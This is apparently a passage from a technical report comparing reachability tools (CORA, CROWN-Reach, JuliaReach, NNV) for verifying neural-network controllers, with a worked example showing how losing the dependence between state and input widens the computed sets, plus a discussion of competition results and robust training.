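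The developers were still preparing their paper on the algorithm in 2026, so the exact procedure is public only through the code. The basic idea is to write the network's output as u = a·x + b + e, where e lies in a known interval that covers the gap between the two linear bounds. Replacing x with the state's Taylor model turns u into a polynomial in the same variables as the state, with e as a remainder. This keeps the linear part of the dependence between u and x through the control step, and any curvature in the controller's response goes into e.

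| Tool | Link between state and input after a non-linear control step | What the tool treats as independent |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | polynomial | neuron errors, and terms removed by order reduction |
| CROWN-Reach | linear | the gap between the linear bounds |
| JuliaReach | none, but links between state variables survive | the control inputs |
| NNV | probably none | probably the control inputs |

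The last row rests on the earlier inference from NNV's documentation and on a remark by Schilling and colleagues. Trapiello and colleagues say much the same, listing NNV among the approaches that break dependencies when switching between tools. Both groups were presenting methods that compete with NNV.

### One control step, calculated in several ways

A small example shows what these differences mean in numbers. Let the state after one control step be

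x(k+1) = x + 0.2x² + u, with u = −ReLU(x),

and let x start between −1 and 1. For positive x, the controller cancels the term x and leaves 0.2x². For negative x, the input is zero and the next state is x + 0.2x². The true next set is therefore [−0.8, 0.2].

A tool with independent boxes computes that x + 0.2x² ranges from −0.8 to 1.2 and u from −1 to 0. Adding the ranges gives [−1.8, 1.2]. This set is 3 wide, although the initial set was 2 wide and the true set has shrunk to 1. Its lower end pairs x = −1 with u = −1, an input that the controller produces only at x = 1.

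With polynomial zonotopes, the state is x = α. The parabola for ReLU on [−1, 1] is (x + 1)²/4, and ReLU lies at most 0.25 below it and never above. Centring this error interval gives the input

u = −0.125 − 0.5α − 0.25α² + 0.125β.

Both formulas contain the same α, so adding u to α + 0.2α² cancels half of the linear term and more than all of the quadratic one:

x(k+1) = −0.125 + 0.5α − 0.05α² + 0.125β.

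This ranges from −0.8 to 0.45. The lower end is exact, and the excess at the upper end comes entirely from the neuron's error.

The table adds three other calculations. The linear bounds calculation uses x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. The star set row is hypothetical because it assumes a plant analysis that keeps the star's weights and encloses only 0.2x² in an interval.

| Method | Computed next set | Width |
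|---|---|---|
| True set | [−0.8, 0.2] | 1 |
| Star set with the link kept | [−1, 0.2] | 1.2 |
| Polynomial zonotope | [−0.8, 0.45] | 1.25 |
| Linear bounds inserted into a Taylor model | [−0.8, 0.7] | 1.5 |
| Independent boxes, exact range of u | [−1.8, 1.2] | 3 |
| Taylor model for the state, separate zonotope for u | [−1.8, 1.7] | 3.5 |

The methods that keep the link give widths between 1.2 and 1.5, while those that drop it give widths of at least 3. In this example, keeping the link matters far more than the choice between flat and curved sets. The star set even gives a slightly narrower result, which suggests that NNV could improve by changing how it passes sets to the plant, without replacing star sets.

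Curved sets help more when the plant is more nonlinear. If 0.5x² replaces 0.2x², the star set's width rises to 1.5, while the true width stays at 1 and the polynomial zonotope's width stays at 1.25.

The last row reflects JuliaReach's approach, whose strength is preserving links between state variables. This example has only one state variable, so there are no links to preserve. The zonotope also encloses ReLU more loosely than its exact range.

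### Published comparisons with NNV

The papers on JuliaReach's and CORA's methods contain little direct evidence about NNV in closed loops. Schilling and colleagues tested problems from the 2021 competition, all with ReLU controllers, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. They compared their tool with NNV only on the unicycle and took NNV's result from the competition, where NNV had run out of memory before finishing.

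JuliaReach verified the unicycle in 93 s after splitting the initial set into 24 parts. Without splitting, it could show that three of the four state variables reached the goal, but the computed range for the sideways position extended slightly below the limit of −0.2. Sherlock, which approximates the network with a polynomial, needed no splitting but took about 525 s, partly because it repeats the analysis for each of the network's two outputs. The sets in NNV's partial result quickly become loose, which Schilling and colleagues attribute to NNV treating the plant analysis as a black box and so losing many dependencies.

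Running out of memory is a different failure from returning a set that is too large, but wider sets can lead to it because they make more neurons uncertain, and the exact star algorithm then produces more stars. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute all of NNV's unknown verdicts in 2025, including the one on the unicycle, to conservativeness and do not mention memory. The 2021 result supports loose sets as a cause, but it also suggests that computing resources may have contributed.

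Schilling and colleagues left NNV out for the remaining problems because it could not solve many of them, so readers can't compare the two tools on the ones it could solve.

Kochdumper and colleagues compared polynomial zonotopes with NNV, but on networks alone. They selected five pairs of an ACAS Xu network and a property, and took the other tools' times from a neural network verification competition. Polynomial zonotopes with recursive splitting proved all five, in 0.16 to 0.43 s each, while NNV proved one, in 0.24 s.

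This result is weak evidence about star sets in general. Three of NNV's four failures are on properties φ3 and φ4, which NNV's exact star method had settled for all 45 networks in 2020. The failures must therefore come from the settings or time limits of NNV's competition entry rather than from what star sets can represent. Polynomial zonotopes also had the benefit of splitting.

In another test, Kochdumper and colleagues drew the output sets of small random networks with two inputs, two outputs and 50 hidden neurons. For the ReLU network, the star set's enclosure was convex but the true output set was not, so the polynomial zonotope fitted the true set more closely. They give no measurements of the difference.

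Kochdumper and colleagues did not include NNV in their closed-loop tests. Polynomial zonotopes took 3 s for the unicycle and 13 s for the ReLU version of TORA, compared with 93 s and 2,040 s for JuliaReach. The team copied the competitors' times from earlier papers, so the computers differed. But the difference in hardware can hardly explain a factor of more than 100 on TORA, where JuliaReach had to split the initial set heavily.

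The ARCH competition, where all tools run on the same server, gives better evidence about NNV. But its 2026 edition adds no data on star sets, because none of the four participating tools used them to analyse the benchmarks.

### CORA as a partial test of where NNV loses precision

NNV uses CORA's plant analysis, and CORA also competes separately as a tool. In 2025, CORA verified the attitude control benchmark in 3.4 s and the quadrotor benchmark in 30 s, while NNV verified neither. Sasaki and colleagues list similar times for CORA in 2026, 5.2 s and 33 s.

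CORA's reachability algorithms can handle these plants, since CORA did not fail on them. The difference must come from what NNV adds or leaves out, namely its own network analysis, the hand-over between the programs, and the plain zonotopes it uses when it calls CORA. This fits the calculation above, where dropping the link more than doubled the width of the computed set in one step.

Several things differ between the two entries, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. CORA's entry represents sets by polynomial zonotopes throughout. The method behind it uses polynomialization for the plant, while NNV's example settings use linearization. CORA can also refine its enclosures of individual neurons automatically. CORA's team tuned the settings for every benchmark, and the two teams may have used different releases of CORA.

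JuliaReach drops the link between state and input but keeps the links between state variables. CORA and CROWN-Reach, which keep the link between state and input, both found proofs for the quadrotor and the standard navigation controller, but JuliaReach and NNV did not. This is what we would expect if the link between state and input were decisive.

JuliaReach's partial result on the quadrotor fits this account. JuliaReach succeeded on the reduced initial set of ±0.004, for which the earlier lower bound on the final altitude range without the link is 0.008 + 5 · 0.008 = 0.048, below the permitted 0.12. If altitude and vertical speed both start with ranges wider than about ±0.01, the bound exceeds 0.12, and the proof must fail unless the tool splits the set.

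Attitude control is an exception to this pattern, because JuliaReach proved it in 5.7 s without reporting a split, even though its method drops the link between state and input. Losing that link therefore cannot by itself explain why NNV failed, which makes the explanation suggested earlier for this benchmark less likely. NNV may also have lost links between the six state variables, enclosed the sigmoid network too loosely, or run with unsuitable settings. The unicycle is a similar case, since JuliaReach proved it with only 21 parts.

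For the double pendulum with the "less robust" controller, JuliaReach proved the property by splitting the initial set into 72 parts, while CORA did not prove it, even though CORA keeps more dependence. Keeping dependence helps, but it does not make up for every other source of over-approximation.

A proper test would run CORA on attitude control three times: once as in the competition, once with plain zonotopes and linearisation but still with a joint set of states and inputs, and once with the second run's settings but with states and inputs passed as separate sets. Comparing the first two runs would show the effect of the curved representation, and comparing the last two would show the effect of keeping the dependence between states and inputs. If CORA still succeeded in the third run, the difference between the tools would have to come from NNV's network analysis or settings.

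### The same task with two controllers

In the navigation benchmark, a robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must be within 0.5 of the origin in both coordinates after 6 s. A square obstacle with opposite corners at (1, 1) and (2, 2) lies directly between start and goal. The organisers designed the benchmark to test whether a controller's training can make it easier to verify.

Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. The standard controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the weights using individual states. The robust controller's training replaced each state with a set of states that represents uncertainty about it, and updated the weights using the whole set.

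| Tool | Robust controller | Standard controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA, 2025 | 2.0 s | 423 s, with recursive splitting |
| CORA, 2026 | 2.3 s | 412 s, with recursive splitting |
| CROWN-Reach, 2025 | 21 s, 25 parts | 129 s, 640 parts |
| JuliaReach, 2025 | 5.2 s | no proof |
| NNV, 2025 | 405 s, with splitting | no proof |

CORA took about 210 times as long on the standard controller as on the robust one in 2025, and about 180 times as long in 2026. CROWN-Reach needed about 26 times as many parts for the standard controller but took only six times as long. Immrax, which assumes the network acts continuously, also has a listed proof only for the robust controller.

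This comparison is cleaner than the one between CORA and NNV because each row keeps the tool, plant, requirement and network architecture the same and varies only the network's weights. However, there is only one controller of each kind, so it is unclear how much of the difference another training run would reproduce.

### How training on sets can help

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe the training only briefly. It passes a set of states through the network to obtain a set of outputs. If the training objective penalises large output sets, the network learns to give similar commands in similar states. Its response becomes less steep, and fewer neurons switch on or off within a typical set.

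Both changes reduce conservativeness, because fewer neurons need a relaxation and a less steep response produces a narrower range of commands, which limits the error added when a tool loses the dependence between state and input. The training may also have increased the safety margin, for example by teaching the robot to pass the obstacle at a greater distance. The competition reports do not separate these effects.

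The benefit of this training is not specific to CORA. JuliaReach and NNV enclose the network in different ways, and both verified the robust controller but failed to verify the standard one. These results matter because Lukas Koller, Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff, who first proposed this kind of training for supervised learning, also develop CORA, so the resulting controllers might have suited CORA's own enclosures.

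A gentler controller may perform worse. For the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) with u(k) = −gx(k) and g between 0 and 1, the earlier formulas multiply the true radius by 1 − g at each step and the radius computed without the link between x and u by 1 + g. A smaller g therefore slows the growth of the computed radius, but it also slows the state's convergence to zero.

| Gain g | Steps until the true radius is below about 1% | Growth of the computed radius over 30 steps |
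|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 230 million-fold |
| 0.3 | 13 | 2,620-fold |

The gentler controller makes the computed set almost 90,000 times smaller after 30 steps, but it takes more than six times as long to bring the system close to zero, which is too slow for a designer who needs a fast response. With a tool that keeps the dependence, the designer could use the faster controller, because the computed set would shrink for both gains.

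CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that both controllers avoid the obstacle and reach the goal in time, so the robust controller had no measurable disadvantage on the navigation task. However, the requirement does not cover how smoothly the robot moves, how much control effort it uses or how well it copes with other starting positions, and the competition reports do not compare the controllers on these.

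A controller also needs testing even if its name suggests it is robust. The double pendulum's "more robust" controller, which its designers trained by imitating another controller, violates its requirement.

Training can also take the whole closed loop into account. Immrax computes reachable sets in a way that supports automatic differentiation, so its developers can calculate how a small change in the network's weights would affect the closed-loop set. They use this to train controllers with robustness guarantees. This training works directly on the set that determines whether the proof succeeds, while training for a narrow set of network outputs affects that set only indirectly.

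### What still limits the tighter tools

Keeping more dependence requires larger descriptions of the sets. When a polynomial zonotope with h dependent terms passes through a quadratic function, the result can have h + h(h + 1)/2 dependent terms. Four terms become 14 after one layer, 119 after two and 7,259 after three. Combining terms with the same powers reduces the 7,259 to at most 494, but each neuron also adds its own error weight, and the next control step starts from this larger description.

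Kochdumper and colleagues recommend order reduction for deep networks, although it discards some of the dependencies the method was meant to preserve. In the ACAS Xu tests, they used quadratic approximations only in the first two layers and linear ones in the rest. They leave automating this choice to future research.

Taylor models avoid some of this growth by limiting the degree of their polynomials and putting everything else into the remainder. But the remainder is an interval, so it is subject to the wrapping effect and can come to dominate the set. Kochdumper and colleagues name rapid growth of the remainder as the main weakness of two other Taylor-model tools, Verisig 2.0 and POLAR. They argue that polynomial zonotopes are less affected because their error terms form a zonotope rather than a box.

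Polynomial zonotopes did not prevent CORA's set from exploding on the docking benchmark, even though the plant is linear. The network has 512 tanh neurons and the initial set is wide, with each position coordinate varying by 36 m and each velocity covering both directions of motion. A quadratic function may fit each neuron poorly over that range, and the large errors then enter the loop as free weights. This would explain why CORA can track CartPole's reachable set for 500 control steps from a small initial set but fails on docking within 40.

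The tools also rely on users to adapt them to particular benchmarks. CORA and JuliaReach have no built-in support for VerticalCAS, which has discrete time steps and nine networks, so both teams wrote special algorithms for it. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranges from 10⁻⁹ to 0.5 depending on the benchmark.

The controllers in these tests are also small. According to Sasaki and colleagues, none has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the largest takes 12 inputs and produces 6 outputs. Tools that check networks in isolation can handle much larger ones. In a closed loop, the tool has to analyse the network again at every control step, and any dependence it drops in one step affects all later steps.
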